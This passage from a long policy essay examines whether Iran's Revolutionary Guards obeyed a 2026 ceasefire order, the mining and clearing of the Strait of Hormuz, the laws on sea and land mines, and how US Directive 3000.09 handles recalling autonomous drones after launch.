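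But Pezeshkian had also announced the order on television. A speech isn't a valid military order, so an officer who heard it would have been right to wait for confirmation. By the end of the day, though, the armed forces' spokesman and Larijani had both publicly defended further attacks. An officer listening to the news would have had little reason to think the leadership wanted the firing to stop.

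The attacks also looked too well organised for every unit to be out of contact, and Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the barrages implied a working command system. Units following a prewar plan could also fire together without talking to anyone, which weakens this evidence. Tollast had also heard reports of a military fibre-optic network, which would have been harder to jam or intercept than radio. A lost order may explain some launches on the first night, but it doesn't explain why senior officials in Tehran defended the attacks.

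### Did the Guards refuse to stop?

The council could legally give the Guards orders. Iran's constitution gives an interim council the supreme leader's powers until a successor is appointed, according to Gulf News' *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue*, and the supreme leader is commander-in-chief. But the Guards had answered only to Khamenei and now appeared to be picking their own targets, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). No elected president had ever had Khamenei's authority over them, and one of the other two council members was publicly promising more attacks.

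Vahidi very probably knew about the order. A security official close to the Guards told Reuters that Vahidi attended every high-ranking meeting. The Institute for the Study of War reports that he oversaw the missile and drone attacks across the Middle East and opposed compromise with the United States. If he refused to pass on the order, the officers who kept firing were obeying their own commander, and a better link to their units wouldn't have helped the president.

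Later reports fit this explanation. *Iran's president says Guards commanders are wrecking ceasefire chances* (2026), by Iran International, describes a tense exchange on April 4 between Pezeshkian and Hossein Taeb, a powerful ally of the new supreme leader. Pezeshkian reportedly accused Vahidi and Ali Abdollahi, the head of the central wartime headquarters, of wrecking the chances of a ceasefire by acting unilaterally. Iran International is a London-based channel that opposes the government, its sources were anonymous, and Pezeshkian had an obvious interest in blaming the generals. But his complaint is consistent with what officials said openly in March.

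### Were the attacks policy?

In a Middle East Forum article, Mardo Soghom doubts that the units ever acted alone. He argues that the large salvo on the first day, followed within hours by attacks on several countries, points to a regional plan. Tehran had repeatedly threatened to widen any war. He also notes that the Guards lost more commanders during the following week, so it would be strange if the political leadership had regained control only then.

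Harisi writes that Iran also hoped the damage its attacks did to the Gulf states would put pressure on President Donald Trump to end the air strikes. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on US bases in Mideast are self-defense, not hostility* (2026) reports that on the day of the apology, Iran's Foreign Ministry called the response to US and Israeli strikes self-defence. By March 22, Tehran was threatening to attack energy infrastructure across the region if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 22, 2026*.

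A regional plan doesn't prove that anyone was directing each launch, since units could have carried it out on advance instructions. Soghom's evidence makes it likely that Tehran had decided before the war to attack the Gulf, but it can't show whether Tehran could still call off the attacks a week later.

The order's exception could also have let the attacks continue. US forces were operating from bases and ships in the region, and Iranian officials said neighbouring territory was being used against them. A missile officer couldn't easily check where an aircraft had taken off, so almost any American base could seem to fall under the exception. The president's office said later on Saturday that Iran would respond decisively to attacks from American bases, according to Thairath. An officer could have kept firing at those bases and believed he was following the order. Strikes on desalination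 plants are much harder to justify under the exception. Iran's UN mission suggested, without giving evidence, that American electronic defences might have diverted weapons onto nonmilitary sites.

The most likely explanation for the attacks after March 7 is that they were the Guards' policy, and that President Pezeshkian, who may sincerely have wanted them to stop, couldn't overrule the Guards' leadership. The Duqm attack is different, because hitting the mediator brought Iran little obvious benefit and Araghchi disowned the attack at once. He may have been telling the truth that a unit chose badly, but his word is almost the only public evidence for it. Even if he was, Iran may still be legally responsible for the attack.

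### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the orders that the Guards' headquarters sent to missile and drone units between March 6 and March 8. If headquarters passed on the council's decision and some units never acknowledged it, the message probably failed to reach them. If headquarters never passed it on, or sent out new target lists for the Gulf, then headquarters itself refused to comply. If units acknowledged the decision and kept launching, that would suggest local commanders disobeyed, unless their targets fell under the exception.

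Those orders wouldn't show whether the council had meant what Pezeshkian announced. To establish that, historians would need the minutes of Friday's meeting and the exact wording of the decision, including who would judge whether an attack had come from a neighbour's territory. For Duqm, they would need the launch record and the unit's advance instructions. If Oman was on the target list, Araghchi's explanation was false. If the instructions excluded Oman, the unit broke them or the drones went astray. If they didn't mention Oman, the unit may have followed its orders and still hit a target Tehran didn't want hit.

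None of this is public. A cruder test would use only launch times and locations, which American and Israeli sensors probably recorded. If some sites stopped firing at the Gulf on Friday night and others continued, the order may have reached only some units. If nearly all of them continued, a decision at the top is more likely. However, bombing was also destroying launchers, so a site could have stopped firing without receiving the order.

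### The ceasefire and the rise of Vahidi

A ceasefire took hold in April. Reports described missile and drone strikes on the UAE on May 4 as renewed, which suggests that attacks on the Gulf had largely paused. Iran could therefore restrain most of its units for weeks, though no order to commanders could switch off the mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Communications may have recovered once the bombing stopped, or the Guards' leaders may have been able to reach the units all along and only now decided to hold fire.

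Pezeshkian called the May strikes "madness" carried out without the civilian government's knowledge, according to an Iran International report summarised in JBizNews' *Iran’s President Brands IRGC Gulf Attacks “Madness” as Rift With Military Deepens* (2026). He reportedly asked to meet Mojtaba Khamenei to demand that the strikes stop immediately. If the report is accurate, he still couldn't order a halt himself two months after his televised announcement.

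This was also a problem for Iran's opponents. Republic World's *Who Is Calling the Shots In Iran?* reports that American officials worried nobody in Tehran had the authority to commit to a deal. A ceasefire signed by the president would do little to stop missile launches if the missile units obeyed someone else.

Meanwhile, power was moving towards Vahidi. Israel killed Larijani in March. Mojtaba Khamenei, wounded in the strike that killed his father, hadn't appeared in public by early May, although RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0* reports that US intelligence believed he had a prominent role in war strategy. RSIS's *The Iran War* cites sources inside Iran who saw Vahidi as the country's de facto leader, while officials continued to deny any divisions. On August 10 the supreme leader formally confirmed Vahidi as commander of the Guards, according to Press TV's *Leader makes new appointments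 to top military posts; Vahidi named IRGC commander* (2026).

The supreme leader also made Abdollahi chief of the general staff and told him to merge the general staff with the central wartime headquarters, which he already ran. The Institute for the Study of War says the aim is to streamline military decisions. Fewer people at the top now need to agree before Iran can send a stop order, and the Guards are much more likely to obey Vahidi than Pezeshkian. But there is no public evidence that the Guards have withdrawn the advance authority they gave to lower ranks before the war. If another strike killed Vahidi and Abdollahi, lower-ranking officers might again have to work from general instructions.

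### If the drones had searched for their own targets

Iran's ballistic missiles arrive within minutes, and its long-range attack drones generally fly to coordinates loaded before launch. Some of these drones cruise at about 180 kilometres an hour and would need more than three hours to reach Duqm. If the stop order had reached every unit at noon on March 7 and every commander had obeyed, a drone launched towards Duqm at 11:55 a.m. would still have arrived after 3 p.m. But Iran could have told Oman which port the drone was heading for, and Oman could have moved people away or tried to shoot it down.

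Suppose the same commanders had drones that could search for air defence radars for six hours. A drone launched at 11:55 could attack anywhere in its search area until almost 6 p.m. Iran might know the area but not which radar the drone would attack. Several Gulf states own the same American-made Patriot radars that US forces use, so a drone searching for that type could hit a neighbour's battery as easily as an American one. The drone also couldn't apply the exception in Pezeshkian's order, because it could detect a radar but not whether anyone had attacked Iran from the country where the radar was.

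Searching drones would also make it harder to work out who was responsible for an attack. Missiles land within minutes, so a missile strike at 5 p.m. would mean that somebody had fired after the noon order, but a drone strike at that hour might come from a commander who had stopped launching on time. Gulf governments could then wrongly conclude that Iran was acting in bad faith, and Tehran could more easily claim that a drone launched after the order had been launched before it. Iran already has one weapon that waits in the air for a target, the 358 missile, which is used against drones, according to reporting cited by Giustozzi in *The Iranian Armed Forces and the Third Gulf War*. A version that searched for targets on the ground would be much more dangerous to neighbouring countries.

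A simple geographic limit could have protected Oman in either case. The advance instructions could have banned any attack there without a new order from Tehran, and a searching drone's navigation software could have enforced the same boundary.

That limit would not have protected the countries that the Guards had decided to attack. To protect them, Iran would have needed to decide before the war who had the authority to order the missile units to stop if the supreme leader was killed, and to give that person a direct, authenticated way to reach the units. The constitution named the council, but the units took their orders through the Guards. Iran had prepared replacements three ranks deep to keep the force fighting, but it had not made sure that the president and his two colleagues on the council could stop it.

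## The mines laid in the Strait of Hormuz

An order to stop in April 2026 would not have removed the mines in the Strait of Hormuz, even if every Iranian unit had obeyed it. Small boats had laid them in March, in a waterway that carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Iran agreed to a ceasefire and promised to reopen the strait, but according to US officials it couldn't find all of its mines. The US military took until late August to clear the main shipping lanes, and on December 3 it destroyed an Iranian drone boat that was trying to lay more.

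### How a sea mine works

A sea mine is one of the oldest weapons that can attack without a further human decision. The crew arms it, chooses its settings and decides where and when to lay it, but a simple trigger determines when it explodes. The US directive excludes mines, but a mine does roughly what an autonomous weapon does, since it waits, senses a ship and explodes.

A contact mine explodes when a ship bumps into it. The classic kind floats on a cable attached to an anchor. An influence mine usually sits on the seabed and explodes when it senses a ship overhead. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the trigger can be sound, magnetism or water pressure, and these mines are much harder to find. Iran has both kinds, according to RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), an interview with the mine warfare specialist Scott Savitz. A drifting mine has no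 anchor, or has broken loose from one, and goes wherever the current takes it.

By default, a mine keeps operating when it loses contact with the people who laid it. It is less dangerous than a searching drone in one respect, because it can't search for a target. A ship can sail round a minefield if its captain knows where the mines are.

### Small boats and missing records

US officials told CBS News that Iran began laying mines in early March, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Iranian deputy foreign minister Majid Takht-Ravanchi denied it in Dawn's *Iran not laying mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), published on March 12, saying, "Not at all. This is not true." Four weeks later, another deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, told ITV News (2026) that Iran had mined the strait and that the mines were still there.

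The Revolutionary Guards' navy, which is separate from Iran's regular navy, used small boats that can each lay two or three mines per trip. The United States had destroyed 44 minelaying vessels by mid-March, but Stimson estimated that the Guards had hundreds of such boats, possibly thousands.

Using so many boats also made it harder to keep records. In June the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, estimated that the main lanes held about 80 mines (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*). Laying them two or three at a time would have taken 27 to 40 trips. On each trip, somebody had to note the mines' positions and get them back to a headquarters that might itself be under attack. If an American aircraft sank the boat on its way home, the only record could have been lost with it.

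On April 10, The New York Times reported that Iran couldn't locate all of its mines and lacked the means to remove them. According to NDTV's summary, US officials said Iran had mined the strait "haphazardly" and it wasn't clear whether Iran had recorded every mine's position. Even some of the recorded mines could drift. The Jerusalem Post adds that decentralised forces laid the mines without a clear chain of command. This would fit mosaic defence, the Guards' doctrine of local independence, but no public evidence shows that the provincial commands ran the mining.

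Many outlets repeated these claims, but all relied on that New York Times report, which cited unnamed US officials. The officials had a reason to make Iran look incompetent just before peace talks, while Iran had a reason to appear competent because it wanted ships to ask its permission and pay for a safe route. ITV reported that the Iranians had maps showing where ships could pass safely. Both accounts could be true, since Iran could know that one channel was safe without knowing the position of every mine outside it.

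Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that the strait would reopen "taking into account technical constraints". Chihi, in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, treats this as an indirect admission that Iran cannot locate its mines. But Araghchi could simply have meant that clearing mines is slow.

There may also have been far fewer than 80 mines. Maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes by September, according to a Financial Times investigation that month, summarised by Stephen N R (2026) in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. The investigation cited only one confirmed sighting of a mine, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Analysts also found no clear support in satellite images for some of Iran's claims.

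### Reopening the strait

President Trump had demanded the "complete, immediate, and safe opening" of the strait as a basis for negotiations. Iran agreed to reopen it hours before his deadline, but the Guards then told ships to avoid the main lanes because of the mines. Nine ships crossed on April 9, compared with more than 130 a day before the war. That weekend an American delegation led by Vice President JD Vance met Iranian negotiators in Pakistan. The lost mines were one reason Iran couldn't quickly comply with American demands, according to the New York Times passage quoted by Political Wire (2026). The Americans would have found it hard to tell how much of the delay was a bargaining tactic, especially because Iran was also seeking a $2 million toll from each ship.

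Later that month the Guards laid more mines, according to a US official and another source cited in Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026). An order withdrawing the boat crews' authority would have prevented this if they had received and obeyed it.

Lin and Eqbali (2026) reported in *Shipping groups want mines cleared, TSS restored for normal Hormuz traffic* that Iran agreed in June to clear the strait within 30 days as part of a preliminary peace agreement. The clause is so badly worded that Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) says only that it "seems" to make Iran responsible. Britain and France had planned a multinational clearance mission, and a British minehunting force reached the region on June 24. But five days later Iran insisted on clearing the mines alone, according to Iran International's *Iran says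 only Tehran will demine Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi even said the strait should never return to its pre-war state, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says European warships near Hormuz are legitimate targets* (2026). By late July, Iran therefore had a political reason to leave the mines in place even if it could find them.

The US military was already clearing the mines in secret, mostly at night. Robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar. When they found a suspicious object, divers could approach it in an inflatable boat and attach an explosive charge.

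On August 25 Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, made the narrower claim that US forces had cleared the internationally recognised shipping lanes (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. Gharibabadi said that only Iran knew where the mines were.

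Iran has since tried to lay more mines. On August 30 US forces struck two launchers on Larak Island that held rockets carrying sea mines. On November 29 an American aircraft destroyed a drone boat before it could lay any mines, according to Eurasia Review's *CENTCOM Forces Destroy Iranian Sea Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*. The strike on December 3 destroyed a second drone boat, according to Schuler (2026), *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*. The next day the Guards claimed that three tankers had hit mines, but nobody has independently confirmed this or similar claims from earlier in the week.

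Central Command says the main routes remain clear and that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under its protection in recent months. But by November 30 the traffic visible to ship trackers was about 6% of normal, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Mines are only part of the reason, because attackers also struck 17 tankers in November, and the confirmed attacks described in these reports involved projectiles.

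### Why obedience would not have been enough

If every commander in the Guards' navy had received the ceasefire order in April and obeyed it at once, the second round of mining would not have happened, and mine-clearing crews would have been safer. But the mines from March would still have been live, for four separate reasons.

The first problem was that nobody had recorded some mines' positions. A commander who wanted to help could have handed over a chart, but it would not have shown those mines. Even a complete chart would have given the wrong position for any mine that had since drifted.

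Iran also apparently had no way to disarm the mines remotely. No public account describes one, and it would be difficult to build. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the command would probably have to travel as sound from a nearby ship or buoy. An enemy might also copy the signal, as with a stop command for drones.

There is also no public evidence that the mines would expire. A timer that disabled a mine after a set period would work even if the mine had drifted and everyone who knew about it was dead. The military drawback is that crews have to go out again under fire to replace the minefield when the timers run out.

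Finally, neither side had enough clearance capacity nearby. Chatham House notes Iran's forces are better at laying mines than removing them. The United States had withdrawn its last dedicated minesweeper from the Gulf in 2025, and its four remaining ones were in Japan. During the Korean War, about 22 American and Japanese minesweepers took 15 days to deal with 225 mines. At that rate, 80 mines would take less than six days, although modern influence mines are harder to find. Savitz thought clearing the strait might take days if Iran held its fire, but months if it didn't, because mine-clearing vessels are slow, predictable and poorly defended.

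Fixing one of these problems would not have fixed the others. Good charts would have shown everyone where the mines were, but without minesweepers ships would still have had to avoid them. A navy with plenty of minesweepers but no charts would have had to search the entire channel and could never be sure it had found every mine. Savitz says a minefield can be effective with no mines at all, as long as people believe there is a threat. By September, insuring a typical supertanker for the crossing could cost about $10 million. A reliable chart would have been useful mainly for showing where there were no mines, but Iran benefited from the doubt, and shipowners might not have trusted a chart from Tehran.

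### The 1907 rules for mines at sea

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Torpedoes, which already moved under their own power, must become harmless if they miss.

The convention is less strict about mines that stay anchored. Governments must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", which the convention doesn't define. Once a government stops watching a minefield, it must notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. At the end of the war, each country must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

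These rules didn't formally apply in the Strait of Hormuz, because the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party. Iran signed it in 1907 but never ratified it, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. Israel isn't on the list. The United States ratified the convention in 1909 but wasn't bound by it in this war.

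The treaty also covers only contact mines. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. Iran could therefore still have had customary obligations. Whether its drifting mines broke the old one-hour rule depends on how long they stayed live, which nobody outside Iran seems to know.

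### How many of 1,000 landmines may stay live

The rules for landmines are much more precise. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, covers mines on land, including those that block beaches and river crossings, but expressly excludes anti-ship mines. The United Nations' official record of its membership, also titled *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties, including the United States and Israel but not Iran.

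The protocol has special rules for remotely delivered mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. The force that uses them must record the estimated area, the number and type of mines, the time of laying and the time until they self-destruct. It must keep copies of these records at a level of command high enough to keep them as safe as possible. Once active hostilities end, it must use the records to protect civilians. If the mines are in areas it no longer controls, it must also share the records with the other side, with some exceptions for security. A similar rule for mines at sea would have required Iran to store copies of its records in a safer place than a small boat.

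Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must also self-destruct after a set time. Any that fail to do so must self-deactivate, which means they become inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good. Manufacturers must design the mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines and they all arm themselves, up to 100 may therefore still be live after 30 days, but no more than one may still work after 120 days. If none of the 100 has blown itself up by then, the backup must have disabled at least 99. Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can achieve this, since a one-in-ten failure rate multiplied by a one-in-a-hundred failure rate is one in 1,000. But this assumes that the two fail independently, and a manufacturing fault that affected both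 could leave many more mines live. Even a deactivated mine still contains explosives that somebody has to remove.

The protocol requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no percentages for them.

The anti-personnel standard would have made a large difference in the Strait of Hormuz. Suppose Iran had laid 80 mines that met it, the last of them on April 23. By May 23, almost four weeks before Iran agreed to clear the strait, at most about eight would have failed to self-destruct. By August 21, the chance that any still worked would have been about 8%. Six days later, after months of dangerous diving, Cooper announced that the lanes were clear. Expiry would have achieved much the same result without divers and without Iran's cooperation after it laid the mines. Iran would still have had to choose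 mines with timers, and shipowners would have had to believe that it had.

### Applying the mine rules to drones

Units could fairly easily keep similar records for drones. A unit could note each drone's launch time, search area, target types and maximum flight time, and send a copy to headquarters before going silent. Ukrainian crews could enter these details in Mission Control before each launch. The record would be less exact than a mine chart, because an anchored mine stays roughly where its crew left it, whereas a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point after half an hour. Headquarters could still use the search area and flight time to warn the other side which district to avoid and until when.

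A drone's battery limits how long it can fly, but its warhead may stay dangerous after the battery runs out. A drone that lands with its fuse armed is in effect a landmine. One designed to land beside a road and wait for a vehicle could remain dangerous for much longer than it can fly, so its users should record where it lands and its fuse should expire.

The 1907 rule is a useful model because its one-hour clock starts when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. A similar rule could require a drone to become harmless a set time after losing its link. A one-hour limit would make no difference to a quadcopter with a twenty-minute battery, but it would cut short the attack of a drone that can search for six hours. The drone's software could run the clock, though jamming near the front might start it soon after takeoff.

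The protocol's 10% failure rate would be far too high for drones. A leftover mine harms only people who come to it, and warnings can keep many of them away, but a drone that fails to stop at its time limit keeps searching for a target. If 200 Ukrainian drones were in the air when a ceasefire began and 10% failed to stop, 20 could still attack before their batteries ran out, which could be enough to restart the fighting.

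Expiry also does not prevent further launches. Mines that switched themselves off after 30 days would not have stopped the Guards from laying new ones in April.

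## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, excludes mines. The weapons it covers must be able to finish their attacks within a set time and area. Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz apparently had no such limit. But the directive doesn't specify which commander may withdraw permission to attack after several commanders have passed it down, or require that the withdrawal be able to reach a weapon in flight.

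The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and later replaced that text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and an update could change any of the 2023 clauses.

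### Human judgment and limits on each attack

The directive's best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target or the operator to be able to stop every weapon after launch. It has a separate category, the operator-supervised weapon, for systems whose operators can step in and end an attack. A drone with no receiver wouldn't fit that category, but senior officials could still approve it as an autonomous weapon.

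The directive's most important clause for recall requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get new instructions from an operator before continuing. Suppose a company sends a drone to search a valley for tanks until 2 p.m. If the drone has found nothing by then, or the wind has blown it into the next valley, it must stop or get new instructions. A drone without a link can't get new instructions, so it must stop. But losing contact at 1 p.m. doesn't trigger the clause, so the drone may keep searching for another hour.

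Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, interprets the clause as requiring a weapon to self-destruct or return to base if it can't get guidance. The actual wording only requires the weapon to end the attack, so a drone that landed in a field with a live warhead might comply.

The clause also treats the intentions of commanders and operators as if they always agreed. If a division commander accepts a ceasefire at 1 p.m. and the company doesn't hear about it, the company's drone is still doing what the company intended. A lawyer could argue that the drone must stop because it no longer matches the division commander's intentions, but the drone can apply only the limits it received before launch.

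### Keeping control of the weapon

The directive requires protection against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the harm that an intruder or a mistaken attack could cause. This requirement can work against recall, because an enemy could also try to break in through the channel that carries stop orders. A designer worried mainly about hackers might leave out the receiver for those orders, and no clause forbids that. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, but a switch that works only on the ground could arguably satisfy this.

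The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which comes closer to requiring recall. That principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show "unintended behavior". But a drone that hits a tank ten minutes into a ceasefire may be behaving as its crew intended, so the principle might not apply.

The 2012 directive's clearest instruction about what a weapon should do when nobody can reach it covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft or vehicles. If communications failed, these weapons could not choose new targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version dropped this rule. The change may matter little in practice, because a drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails would count as an autonomous weapon anyway and would normally need senior approval.

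### Testing and senior approval

Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Before the department fields it, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can fix drones before they are launched, but not a drone that is already out of contact. No clause specifically requires testers to measure how long a stop order takes to get from a higher headquarters to the crew and then to the weapon. They could easily add this to an exercise by jamming the radios and timing the order.

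The directive also requires monitoring after fielding, to identify when changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for more tests. The Pentagon's record on a separate monitoring guideline is not encouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

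The directive normally requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research at the first review and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire at equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though both aircraft that Patriots shot down by mistake in 2003 had crews.

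A drone that hunts for tanks isn't exempt from review, because the directive treats "tanks" as a general class, not a specific group that a person has selected. Modifying an ordinary drone to choose its own targets also requires a review. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must make sure that nobody makes such a change without approval. An American brigade therefore couldn't properly convert its drones with new software without that approval, as a Ukrainian brigade might.

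The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A statutory provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers. Because the reviews are largely hidden from the public, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have ever required a receiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that no weapon was known to have gone through a review, and an official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

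### Who may withdraw permission

The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. This covers everyone in a chain of delegation, from the general who gives permission to the crew that launches the weapon. But no clause makes a particular level of command responsible for withdrawing permission.

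A division commander can still order any unit in the division to stop under the ordinary rules of command. The directive leaves the practical details to other orders. For example, if the division's headquarters is destroyed, the company needs to know whether to obey a stop order from the brigade alone and how long it may act on permission it can no longer confirm.

The 2026 presidential memorandum might lead to a firmer requirement. It calls for AI systems to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon put that definition into the directive and applied it to each weapon in flight, a drone without a radio would not meet it. The Pentagon could instead interpret the definition loosely and count a software change between flights as corrective action.

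The memorandum is more definite about who must not be able to stop a system, and says that no company or adversary may have the means to disable AI that American troops depend on. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes, as background, a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contractual assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The memorandum's restriction would still allow commanders to have an off switch, but the designers would have to secure it well enough that nobody else could use it.

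### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux thinks the directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon and get it approved, but gives commanders too little guidance on when, where and how to use one. He notes that the directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. In his view, people control a weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and deciding when to launch it, so the Pentagon shouldn't fixate on what an operator can do after activation. He proposes a framework based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

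Certification means the people who plan and launch these attacks have trained for them. One organisation, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, would be responsible for doctrine and training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.

Under the authority pillar, policy would state which levels of command may release which weapons. Deveraux would copy the arrangements for the Army Tactical Missile System, a long-range missile, and for scatterable mines. A division or a joint task force might control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release others. He warns against reserving every decision for the defense secretary or a combatant commander, because units would then hardly be able to use the weapons. He would consider the requirement for human judgment met if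 a certified staff has planned a lawful attack.

Restrictions could ban attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Staffs would also fill in a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. These measures partly address the concerns of critics such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that machines can judge whether a target is legitimate. Sparrow accepts that recognising surrender is seldom a problem in some roles.

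Commanders remain accountable for the missions they authorise. Deveraux wants set procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation.

### A division tries to stop an attack

Suppose a division authorises searching drones against enemy tanks from noon to 6 p.m. The brigade below it restricts them to one valley, limits each flight to two hours and requires a drone to stop searching after 30 minutes without human contact. A company launches six drones at 1 p.m. At 1:30 the division learns of a ceasefire and orders everyone to stop. The brigade gets the order at once, but the enemy has just jammed its radio link to the company, and a courier can't reach the company until 3 p.m.

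Deveraux's framework would have helped before the launch. The crew is qualified, each level has used the authority it was given, and the drones will stay in the valley and look only for tanks. After 1:30, the outcome depends on the company's own link to its drones. If the jamming cuts that link too, the drones stop searching at 2 p.m., an hour before their flights would have ended.

If the company can still communicate with its drones, the contact limit never takes effect. The company hasn't heard about the ceasefire, so the drones can search until 3 p.m. The directive's clause about asking for new instructions wouldn't help either, because those instructions would come from the same company. The company could also launch more drones. If the courier never arrived, it could keep launching until 6 p.m., and its last drones could search until 8 p.m.

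Investigators could later find out where the order was held up, and their report would help with the next mission, but they might not find anyone to blame. The division acted promptly, the brigade sent a courier, and the company had no reason to think its permission had ended.

The division could have reduced the danger by making the company's permission depend on contact with the brigade. If the company had been required to stop launching and bring back its drones after 30 minutes without hearing from the brigade, the attacks would have ended soon after 2 p.m. But an enemy could then halt the company's attacks in any battle by jamming the brigade's radio for half an hour.

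### Is existing practice enough?

The directive arguably doesn't need to cover any of this, because armed forces already control delegated fire through rules of engagement, release authorities and weapons control statuses. Commanders can adapt these controls to each theatre much faster than the Defense Department can rewrite a directive. The controls can also work well, as when the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire in 2003.

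This argument is good on who may withdraw permission but weaker on whether the withdrawal will take effect. Headquarters could reach the Patriot batteries, and no missile in the air could search for hours. The Army's long-range missiles land within minutes, so deciding who may launch them provides nearly all the control a commander needs. Scatterable mines are a better comparison, and armies rely on self-destruct timers as well as release authority to control them.

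Critics can fairly say that the directive requires human judgment but provides no way to change that judgment after launch. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine has a similar weakness. According to NDTV, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't provide them. Classified rules of engagement may fill some of these gaps, but they can't make up for equipment a weapon lacks, such as a receiver on a drone already in flight.

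The Pentagon could therefore leave the choice of commander to existing practice and use the directive to require that each weapon have, at minimum, either a tested way to receive a stop order or a search time short enough that a late attack would be tolerable. The three officials who approve each weapon could ask for the test results before it enters service.

### A new command and a dispute over definitions

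The Pentagon is planning a four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027, for initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each of the armed services will set up a component command.

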